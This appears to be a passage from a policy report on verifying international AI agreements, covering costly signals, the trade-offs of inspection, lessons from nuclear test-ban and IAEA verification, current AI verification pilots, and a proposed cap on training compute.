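The example assumes that trust is worth the same to both states, but a concealing state may have more to gain from it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would want to avoid a preventive attack even more than a restrained government would, because it would expect to dominate its rivals later. If the concealing state in the example valued trust at 100, it would accept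 inspection even if it lost 80 by being inspected.

Patell and Guest direct this objection mainly at burdens that a state bears whatever it does later. The objection is weaker against an inspection that would expose and end a hidden project, since the state would lose what it hoped to gain. But a state that plans to break its word in five years may have nothing to hide today, and inspection would burden it no more than it would a sincere state. A more aggressive government may also replace a sincere one. Repeated inspections can show whether a state is hiding something now, but not what it will want once it has a large lead.

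### Kinds of costly signal

Political scientists have adapted Spence's idea to relations between states. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties her hands by making a public promise that voters would punish her for breaking. She sinks costs by paying up front, for instance to mobilise troops.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can partly recover them by keeping its word.

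In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of all four kinds of signal. A government or company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can sink costs by building large testing facilities, and take on instalment costs by agreeing to ongoing verification or to tools that account for the chips in its data centres. The brief counts investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to understand, as a reducible cost.

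These examples all place a burden on the sender, but not necessarily a greater one on an insincere sender. A testing facility costs the same to build whether or not its owner has a secret project elsewhere. Ongoing verification is a more promising signal because a state with a secret project has to hide it from inspectors at every visit.

Quek's experiments suggest that a low-cost signal is often no more credible than a free one. This was true of sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, for which only a high cost raised credibility. Reducible costs, however, made a signal more credible even when they were low. A state might therefore signal good intent better by paying a deposit that it gets back if it keeps the agreement than by spending the same sum on hosting visits. Patell and Guest discuss a similar scheme, in which the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it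 broke its commitment. They warn that this has little precedent and that the deposit might be too small to matter to a state that expects to dominate its rivals.

### Reassurance between rivals

When two rivals distrust each other, whichever makes the first gesture takes a risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. This is plausible because a gesture exposes any state to exploitation, but an untrustworthy state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev's steps to withdraw from Europe in the late 1980s, many of them unilateral, were hard to reconcile with a plan to expand and eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers.

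A gesture signals good intent only if the right amount is at stake. An untrustworthy state will cooperate when little is at stake and wait for a better opportunity, while even a trustworthy state won't take the risk if the stakes are too high. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. Benign players earned most if both players cooperated, while hostile players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

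Benign players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round when the stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest, so cooperation at high stakes was much better evidence of good intent. But benign players were less willing to cooperate when the stakes were high. Pairs of benign players were therefore most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

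Even then, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round at intermediate stakes when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign. Students playing for a dollar or two are a poor stand-in for governments, but they knew the exact rules and payoffs. Rival governments do not, so they may find it even harder to reassure each other.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, finds the same trade-off in a model of states deciding whether to join an international institution. If the burden of joining is too light, unreliable states join, benefit from the others' cooperation and then break their promises, but if it is too heavy, reliable states stay out. The voluntary White House accord probably puts a fairly light burden on companies.

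### Which checks would separate the two

How much a party risks by accepting an inspection depends on what it is hiding. A developer that has invented its test scores has a lot to fear from an inspector who repeats the tests, but a state with a secret project at another site does not, because its declared models can pass honestly. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

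The following ratings are rough judgements about a state that may have a hidden project.

| Check | Extra cost to a state with a hidden project | What a sincere state may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test reports | Very low, since its reports on declared models can be honest | Little beyond the reports |
| Repeating tests at a declared laboratory | Low, since the project is somewhere else | Some details of its models and tests |
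| Private interviews with staff chosen by the inspectors | Moderate, since it must keep informed people away or coach them | Technical methods and staff movements |
| Accounting for all large-scale AI computing | High, since it must explain or hide the project's chips | The size and reliability of its computing base |
| Short-notice visits to undeclared sites | High, since inspectors may find the project | Military and intelligence secrets |

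The first two checks are the most clearly about safety procedures, but they are the least useful for exposing a hidden project, so accepting them signals little about a state's intentions. The more demanding checks would better distinguish sincere states from those hiding a project, but they would also burden sincere states more.

### Why a sincere state may refuse

The same conflict has held back arms control. Two rivals could often save a great deal by agreeing not to build weapons, yet such agreements are uncommon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this mainly to the information that monitoring gives away. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but the same access may show them how to attack the inspected state. If catching cheating takes more access than is safe to give, the two sides cannot agree, even if both would prefer fewer weapons.

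Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required, because it feared inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the regime believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq was not sincere about disarming, since it had hidden much of its earlier work and planned to resume it after sanctions ended. But its obstruction was a poor guide to whether it had such weapons at the time. In 2002, American intelligence agencies still concluded, based almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were active. Inspections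 never settled the question, and this contributed to the invasion the next year.

Coe and Vaynman's account implies that the same inspection harms a closed state's security more than an open one's. If a free press already reports on a country's economy and politics, and civilian firms own the sites, inspectors will learn little of military value beyond whether the country is complying. They could learn much more in a country where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. Accepting inspection may therefore show that a state has few secrets rather than good intent. In an agreement between the United States and China, inspections might harm China's security more, because its government controls the press, even if both governments were equally sincere.

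The United States has secrets to protect too, including some of its test procedures. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for evaluating the hacking abilities of frontier models. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the planned AI talks between the United States and China, the benchmark would be classified because the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. To confirm that an American laboratory had run this test properly, a Chinese inspector would need to know what was in it.

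### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns that better inspection technology can make the problem worse, even though it might let inspectors learn more from less access. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain amount of computing. Because the same cluster of chips may serve companies, spies and the military, an inspector who measures a training run there may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

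AI tools that help inspectors detect undeclared training can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Routine compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing hardware is. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival with better tools could infer from the stored data in a few years.

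Suppose a rival needs its inspectors to spend at least 20 days a year in a state's data centres to be confident that the state is complying. The state can tolerate up to 30 days before the inspectors learn too much, so the two can agree on anything from 20 to 30 days. Better analysis tools then reduce the time the inspectors need to 15 days, but also let them learn as much in 12 days as they used to learn in 30. The state can now tolerate only 12 days, so no number of days satisfies both sides. If the tools had improved only the detection of cheating, the range would have widened to between 15 and 30 days.

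Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. A state that fears spying will share less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Daley bases this warning on earlier negotiations, and nobody has yet tested it on a working AI agreement.

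### What a refusal reveals

A refusal is weak evidence of bad intent if most sincere states would refuse too. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage, so a Soviet government that meant to comply had a reason to limit them, as did one that meant to cheat. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections.

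Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a state is sincere. The rival proposes inspections so intrusive that only 20 per cent of sincere states and 5 per cent of concealing ones would accept. If the state accepts, the chance that it is sincere rises to 86 per cent. If it refuses, the chance falls only to 56 per cent, so treating the refusal as proof of a hidden project would be a serious mistake.

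If inspections protected secrets unrelated to compliance, both acceptance and refusal would be useful evidence of a state's intent. For example, if 90 per cent of sincere states and 20 per cent of concealing ones would accept, acceptance would raise the chance that a state is sincere from 60 to 87 per cent, and refusal would lower it to 16 per cent. The inspections must still be able to expose a hidden project, or concealing states will accept them as readily as sincere ones.

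*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one such system. States would install single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing the underlying information. According to the report, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Daley is more cautious. He wants inspected states to be able to confirm what inspectors collected and kept, but notes that researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks only in a few narrow verification tasks, not across a whole system under attack by a rival state.

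### Do agreements change behaviour or only select the well-behaved?

If accepting inspection is a good signal of intent, the states that accept are mostly those that would have behaved well anyway, so their good conduct afterwards is poor evidence that the agreement improved anything. Political scientists have the same difficulty in judging treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in the 1990s that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done without them.

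Researchers have disagreed about whether signing Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, in which states promise to avoid certain restrictions on currency and payments, changes how states behave. As Martin recounts, Simmons found in 2000 that states complied mainly when it was easy for them. Von Stein then modelled how states decided to sign, and concluded in 2005 that the commitment had "little constraining power independent of the factors that lead states to sign". Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both attract states that are already likely to comply and constrain them once they sign. They compared signatories with similar states that had not signed, and still found that signing had a substantial effect.

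Even if von Stein is right, signing Article VIII could be a useful signal, because it could help other governments identify the states that were likely to comply. But supporters of inspection could not then also credit the treaty with all the signatories' good behaviour. Joining does not guarantee good behaviour either, and Martin cites a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments about 25 per cent of the time when war comes.

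AI agreements will raise the same question, since several leading developers had publicly committed to risk assessments before any law required them. Suppose ten developers join an agreement and ten stay out. The following year, nine of the joiners and four of the others run the agreed tests, a gap of 50 percentage points. If eight of the joiners and four of the others were already running the tests, the agreement probably accounts for only about 10 of those points. It might still prevent some joiners from dropping the tests later, when a rival is ahead. To find out, governments would need to record what each developer was doing before the agreement and follow both groups for several years.

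## The case that early, imperfect checks prepare for better ones

An agreement that changes nobody's behaviour at first may still be good preparation for a later one. It takes years to train inspectors, pass laws that give them access, and get rival states to agree on equipment they both trust. If governments wait until researchers can measure how safe an AI model is, they will have to start this work from nothing. Supporters of early checks would start now, having inspectors practise on today's unproven safety procedures and then check outcomes once researchers can measure them.

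Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that serious efforts need to begin now and that existing technology is enough for a first set of checks.

This argument doesn't require the procedures to work. But much of what inspectors build must also be useful for checking outcomes, and governments must be willing to drop the old checks when better ones become available.

### What carries over to outcome checks

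| What governments build now | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Secure channels for testing secret models | Yes, since an evaluator can run any test through them |
| Ways to confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Yes, since an outcome check on the wrong model is worthless |
| Incident reporting | Yes, since incidents are outcomes |
| Legal access | Mostly, if the law lets inspectors examine models as well as documents |
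| Trained inspectors | Partly: people who can test models will still be useful, but people who can only audit paperwork may not be |
| Trust between rivals | Partly, since it may fade when governments or staff change |
| Records of past compliance | Only if somebody also recorded what happened afterwards |
| Checklists and pass marks | No |
| Firms that earn their living from the old checks | No, and they may resist new ones |

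Some procedural checks are much better preparation for checking outcomes than others. An inspector who repeats a developer's dangerous-capability tests needs access to the model, a secure way to run the tests, and proof that she has the right model, all of which she would also need to check outcomes. An auditor who reads the minutes of a safety committee doesn't need any of these.

Nuclear arms control has included two long attempts to improve verification, one for a ban on nuclear tests and one for civilian nuclear material.

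### Preparing to verify a nuclear test ban

In July 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They agreed that tests in the air or the sea would be easy to notice. But a deep underground test would produce only seismic waves, which can resemble those of an earthquake. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 listening posts, but nobody built it (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*).

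Experts went on meeting occasionally until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would achieve little without a permanent group. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would analyse their data. There was no treaty to verify, so the group practised mainly on earthquakes.

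In the early years, analysts read each station's recordings by eye and sent the main measurements abroad by telex. The group then ran three global trials:

- In 1984, stations exchanged mostly these short summaries.
- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings of ground motion, which experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed.
- From 1995 to 2000, more than 50 countries helped to run a prototype of a single international data centre in Arlington. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

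Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators exploited "a window of political opportunity" and drew heavily on the group's work. The prototype's software later went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna, and many scientists who had trained on the prototype supported the work there.

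The group's work did not create that opportunity. The group had been working for 18 years when the negotiations began, after the end of the Cold War. Its preparation probably saved time once governments were ready, although the people who say so most firmly were members of the group. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, also credits the group's years of work.

The treaty's other three monitoring networks, which detect explosions underwater and in the atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive material, offer a rough comparison. Ringdal (1996) described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the group. Yet the negotiators agreed on all four, so long preparation was not essential to an agreement. The group may have helped with the other networks too, because Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the design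 of the whole system, had been a member since 1976 and already had the respect of many of the other delegations' scientists.

Even after this preparation, construction was slow. The organisation in Vienna had nine staff in March 1997 and 80 monitoring stations in 2005, according to its anniversary history, CTBTO. By November 2021 it had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities. The treaty had still not entered into force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so, but the network had detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

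This history supports starting early more than it supports checking unproven procedures. A seismic station detects the banned explosion itself, so the group was preparing to check outcomes from the beginning. Seismologists could also find out how well their methods worked. After the Cold War, they compared recordings from a large Norwegian station with American and Soviet test records and found that the station had detected every test, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Confirming that AI developers ran their safety tests doesn't show inspectors whether those tests work.

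The negotiations also showed how hard it can be to leave room for better checks. Russia wanted the treaty to start with a practical set of methods and add new ones over time. France, Britain and the United States objected that this would commit them to open-ended verification. A government may accept weak inspections partly because they are weak, and it will then resist a clause that allows stronger ones.

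Technical cooperation did not guarantee political support either. In May 1996 the chairman of the negotiations proposed that the treaty take effect only after every state hosting certain monitoring facilities had ratified it. India, which opposed the treaty's terms, responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. A state may be willing to join a technical trial but withdraw if other governments treat its participation as a promise to sign.

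### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a more modest treaty in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither had ratified it by the late 1980s, officially because they disagreed about how to measure explosions. The Soviet Union favoured seismic measurements, while the United States wanted CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

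In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out the methods on each other's test sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The Soviets had insisted on this trial before they would settle the verification rules, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both ratified the treaty in 1990.

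Participants valued the contact between the two sides at least as much as the measurements. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the Soviet weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin recalls that the two teams built trust gradually and that all their later collaborations depended on that trust. The experiment was possible only because relations had already improved under Gorbachev, so it probably did more to strengthen the improvement than to cause it.

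Van der Vink and Paine (1993), however, argue in *The Politics of Verification* that seismic methods could already measure Soviet tests well enough, and that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX partly to put off a complete test ban. CORRTEX requires inspectors to bury a cable at a known site before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government regarded these limits "as virtues", because time spent on an irrelevant technique made it easier to resist a complete ban.

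The Nevada trial did little to show that CORRTEX was better. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured 140, a difference within the method's margin of error. Van der Vink and Paine worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in the dispute, but the official's admission is strong evidence for their view of the motives. They also accept that the two countries set a useful precedent by agreeing to intrusive verification.

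Opponents of stricter AI rules could use procedural checks in the same way. A government that wanted to avoid outcome checks could propose several years of talks on how to audit safety paperwork and cite the talks as progress.

The same treaty is also one of the best arguments for starting with an imperfect agreement. Seismic waves travel more easily through the rock under some test sites than others, so a formula based on American tests in Nevada overestimated the size of explosions elsewhere. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave 300 kilotons. American officials corrected for this when estimating Soviet tests, but by too little, and throughout the 1980s they accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

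The 1974 treaty required the two countries to exchange data that would have improved the correction, but only after they ratified it. American senators held up ratification partly because they doubted the measurements, and this delayed the data that would have made verification better. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

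Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards*, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). From 1972 the IAEA used a standard agreement under which inspectors mainly verified the nuclear material a state had declared. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), these checks were effective at deterring states from diverting declared material to weapons.

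IAEA safeguards did not stop Iraq from using undeclared material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the areas they knew about covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq carried out some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to the ones they inspected. The safeguards agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in declared facilities, so they learned little about nuclear activities elsewhere in the country.

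After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections on 3 April 1991. The IAEA's team of 35, which included some of its own experienced inspectors, reached Iraq on 14 May. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, reports that the UN's missile and chemical weapons teams took longer to get ready because their members had not worked together in an established organisation. Thorne led one of the IAEA's inspections and may have been inclined to praise his colleagues, but the IAEA's six weeks was certainly fast.

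The inspectors also needed outside intelligence, which ordinary safeguards had never given them. On the first visit they found most of the declared nuclear fuel and noticed that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had an enormous electricity supply, but they could not yet prove that Iraq had a secret programme. Intelligence agencies then provided evidence that Iraq was enriching uranium with large magnets and had dug up and moved some of the equipment.

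On the second visit, Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp while lorries left through a rear exit. Two inspectors saw the convoy from a water tower, and two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. Under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment programme on 7 July, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

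The IAEA and its member states then reviewed the whole system. They made some changes under existing law, including a 1992 rule on what states must report about the design of nuclear facilities and when. Other changes needed a new legal agreement, the *Additional Protocol*, whose standard text the agency's board approved in May 1997. The protocol gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site and much more information about a state's nuclear industry. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work.

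The protocol was a compromise. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of sensitive equipment and let inspectors verify the reports, but states agreed to report only exports, without systematic verification. States could also decline to join the protocol. By March 2009, 90 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a protocol in force, but Iran, Brazil, Egypt and three other states with more than one nuclear facility did not.

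A war prompted this reform by exposing a weakness in the basic agreement that routine inspections had not revealed. The agreement had stayed the same for 19 years. Rosenthal and colleagues list Iraq's secret programme and worries about North Korea among the reasons the negotiations succeeded, along with American leadership and strong technical support from the IAEA. They add that Iraq, having lost the war, could not influence the agency's discussions.

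But having an agency in place made it easier to respond to the shock. It already had laboratories, inspectors it could send to Iraq, and a board that could negotiate new rules. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such agency, and a later attempt to add verification to it failed. The early safeguards therefore helped the later ones, but in the meantime other governments had less reason to suspect Iraq than they should have had. Supporters of early AI checks should count both effects.

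### Is early building worth the cost?

Suppose it costs a government 10 to build a system of procedural checks now. There is a 40 per cent chance that outcome checks become possible and that the existing system saves a delay worth 40. The expected gain is

(0.40 × 40) − 10 = 6

Now add a 20 per cent chance that the system freezes a bad standard in place, at a cost of 40:

6 − (0.20 × 40) = −2

With these invented figures, building early is a mistake if the chance of freezing a bad standard is above 15 per cent. The history of safeguards suggests that such a chance is realistic, although one case isn't enough to estimate it.

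The calculation so far leaves out the savings from reusing the early system. If outcome checks become possible, the government will have to pay for inspectors and secure channels then, unless it already has them. Suppose a new system would also cost 10. If the government can reuse everything it built earlier, it saves 10 in the 40 per cent of cases where outcome checks become possible. That is worth 4 on average, which turns the loss of 2 into a gain of 2. If it can reuse only half, it saves 2 on average and breaks even.

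A government could also lower the chance of freezing by building the tools without adopting a standard. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for 20 years by running non-binding trials. If that removed the risk completely, the expected gain in the example would return to 6, even without savings from reuse. But a voluntary trial does nothing in the meantime to stop careless or dishonest developers.

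AI developers also change their models too quickly for a 20-year trial. Daley recommends joint testing in short cycles that participants can revise, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises. He wants AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists to test what each verification system detects, what secrets it leaks, and how quickly it gives a warning, before governments commit to negotiating positions.

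### Current AI verification pilots

Several groups have begun work of this kind. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them having to show its data to the others. Harack believes that companies and safety institutes could already use this approach on a large scale. However, he and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both doubt that confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by a major state.

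Evaluators could use this pilot's method directly for outcome checks, by measuring a secret model's behaviour with questions the developer never sees.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that repeats declared computations, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives three examples of claims that such tools might check, and they would serve different purposes:

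- If inspectors could confirm that a company is running *a particular model* that passed certain tests, they could be sure that an outcome check applied to the model in use.
- If they could confirm that chips are only running models and *not training new ones*, they could enforce a capability limit.
- If they could confirm that training follows *agreed code and data*, they would be verifying a procedure.

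Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded red team attacks verification tools installed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers. The red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These trials test the verification tools rather than AI models, so they would be useful whatever inspectors decide to check. Of these projects, they most resemble the seismic trials, because they can show how often a method fails before anyone relies on it. Amodo's account of both its own project and Lucid's describes plans more than results, and both firms would benefit from more spending on verification.

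### The July 2026 call for tools to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the risk that AI systems will soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An early version listed 1,171 names, and there were more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

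They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development across all the leading developers. They argue that society may need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed building such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

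Amodo reads the statement as a reason to build verification tools. The statement does not mention verification, but the reading is sensible because companies and countries are unlikely to slow down for long unless they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. The statement supports the case for preparing early, because its signatories want the tools to exist before anyone decides to use them.

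The case for practising early is weaker for checks on safety procedures. To slow AI development together, governments would mainly need to know who has large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are being used for. Inspectors could prepare for that by counting chips and looking for undeclared training runs. Checking whether a developer had completed its safety tests would teach them little about either task.

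## The case for spending scarce capacity on capability limits instead

Checking compliance with safety procedures may do some good and still be a mistake, because the people who do it could do something more useful. Few diplomats understand AI, and few engineers are qualified to inspect an AI developer. Legislators can give the subject only so much attention, and rival states will accept only so many foreign inspectors, whom they suspect of spying. Some people would therefore use this capacity for capability limits and wait to check safety procedures until researchers know which ones work.

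Verifying a safety procedure has an *opportunity cost*, which is the value of the best other use of the inspectors' time. Suppose a team of inspectors could raise compliance with a procedure from 60 to 90 per cent, and the procedure, when followed, has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. The team would raise the chance of preventing the catastrophe by 6 percentage points. If it could instead raise compliance with a capability limit by the same amount, and the limit had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe, the gain would be 15 points. Checking the procedure might be worthwhile, but the team would do more good by checking the limit.

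These figures are invented. They depend on two disputable assumptions, that a limit is more likely to work than a procedure and that states would agree to a limit.

### A proposed cap on training

The most detailed proposal for a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They want the United States and China to lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

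Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform:

- States would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is below the frontier of 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times as many.
- A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
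- Anyone could carry out a smaller run without permission.
- People could keep using models that already exist, but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce this. Each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would register the chips' serial numbers and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, then use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to see what the chips were doing. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

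Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take too long to break the cap.

Capability limits don't require a working safety procedure, because they aim to prevent a superintelligent model from being trained at all. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a model safe, so a licence based on passing tests would offer little protection.

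### What inspectors would have to do

Enforcing a cap and checking safety procedures call for different work.

| | Cap on computing power | Safety procedures |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | Chips, power use, network traffic and declared workloads | Test records, code, training data and staff |
| Skills they need most | Stocktaking and hardware engineering | Knowledge of how developers train and test models |
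| Where they work | Every sizeable data centre | A few developers |
| What counts as a breach | A number above the cap | Often a matter of judgement |
| What a perfect inspection can miss | A dangerous model trained below the cap | A procedure that doesn't work |

A cap on computing gives inspectors a clearer question to answer than a safety procedure does, which matters when the two governments distrust each other. The governments can argue for months about whether a red-teaming exercise was thorough enough, but they have less room to argue about whether a training run used ten times the permitted computing.

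However, the MIRI agreement would still require inspectors to read code and data. Before any training run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show them all its training code and data. They would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, which inspectors cannot detect by counting chips. Governments would have to enforce that restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

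A cap may also need more inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford $500,000 worth of chips, so there are probably far more clusters above the limit than there are nuclear facilities. Smaller clusters would also be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

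Verifying capability limits and verifying safety procedures compete less for inspectors than the opportunity-cost argument implies, because someone who can count chips in a warehouse can't necessarily judge a test for biological weapons knowledge. They compete more directly for negotiators and access. A state that has just agreed to let foreigners read its developers' safety records may be unwilling to concede more.

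### Is computing power a better guide to danger?

A cap on computing power also has a validation problem. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so they use computing power as an "available proxy". They also concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

The cap still has a better record than most safety procedures. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and none had come close to ending civilisation. Models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> looked harmless. The likely mistake with a cap is also less dangerous, since setting it too low deprives people of useful technology, whereas relying on a worthless test may lead them to release a dangerous model.

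That record applies only to the training methods of the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one trained today with nine times as much computing. After a little over four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which needs no approval and which sixteen chips could finish in a week, would produce a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup>.

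The computing needed may fall faster. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* puts the fall at several times a year, and possibly ten times or more, but says that changing some of the assumptions could alter certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. At ten times a year, the unmonitored run would catch up in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design that modern language models use, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

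This is why the MIRI agreement restricts research as well as computing. Those restrictions would have to cover data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs were 100,000 times smaller than the proposed cap, so the balance may differ at the frontier. But if the balance is similar, a ban on new algorithms alone would leave the larger source of progress unrestricted. Scher and colleagues also want to control how data is selected and generated, though it is hard to see how an inspector could tell which filtered web datasets count as forbidden research.

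### The acceleration of 2026

Recent OpenAI figures on *pretraining loss* suggest that the problem may be getting worse. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, and *perplexity* expresses the same thing on another scale.

OpenAI published the loss, a measure of prediction error, for 13 models tested on its own code. At METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI's models improve as much on this measure in one year as they used to in seven.

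A developer can lower the loss by using more computing power, which a cap would prevent, or by using the same computing power better, which a cap would not prevent. The trend alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

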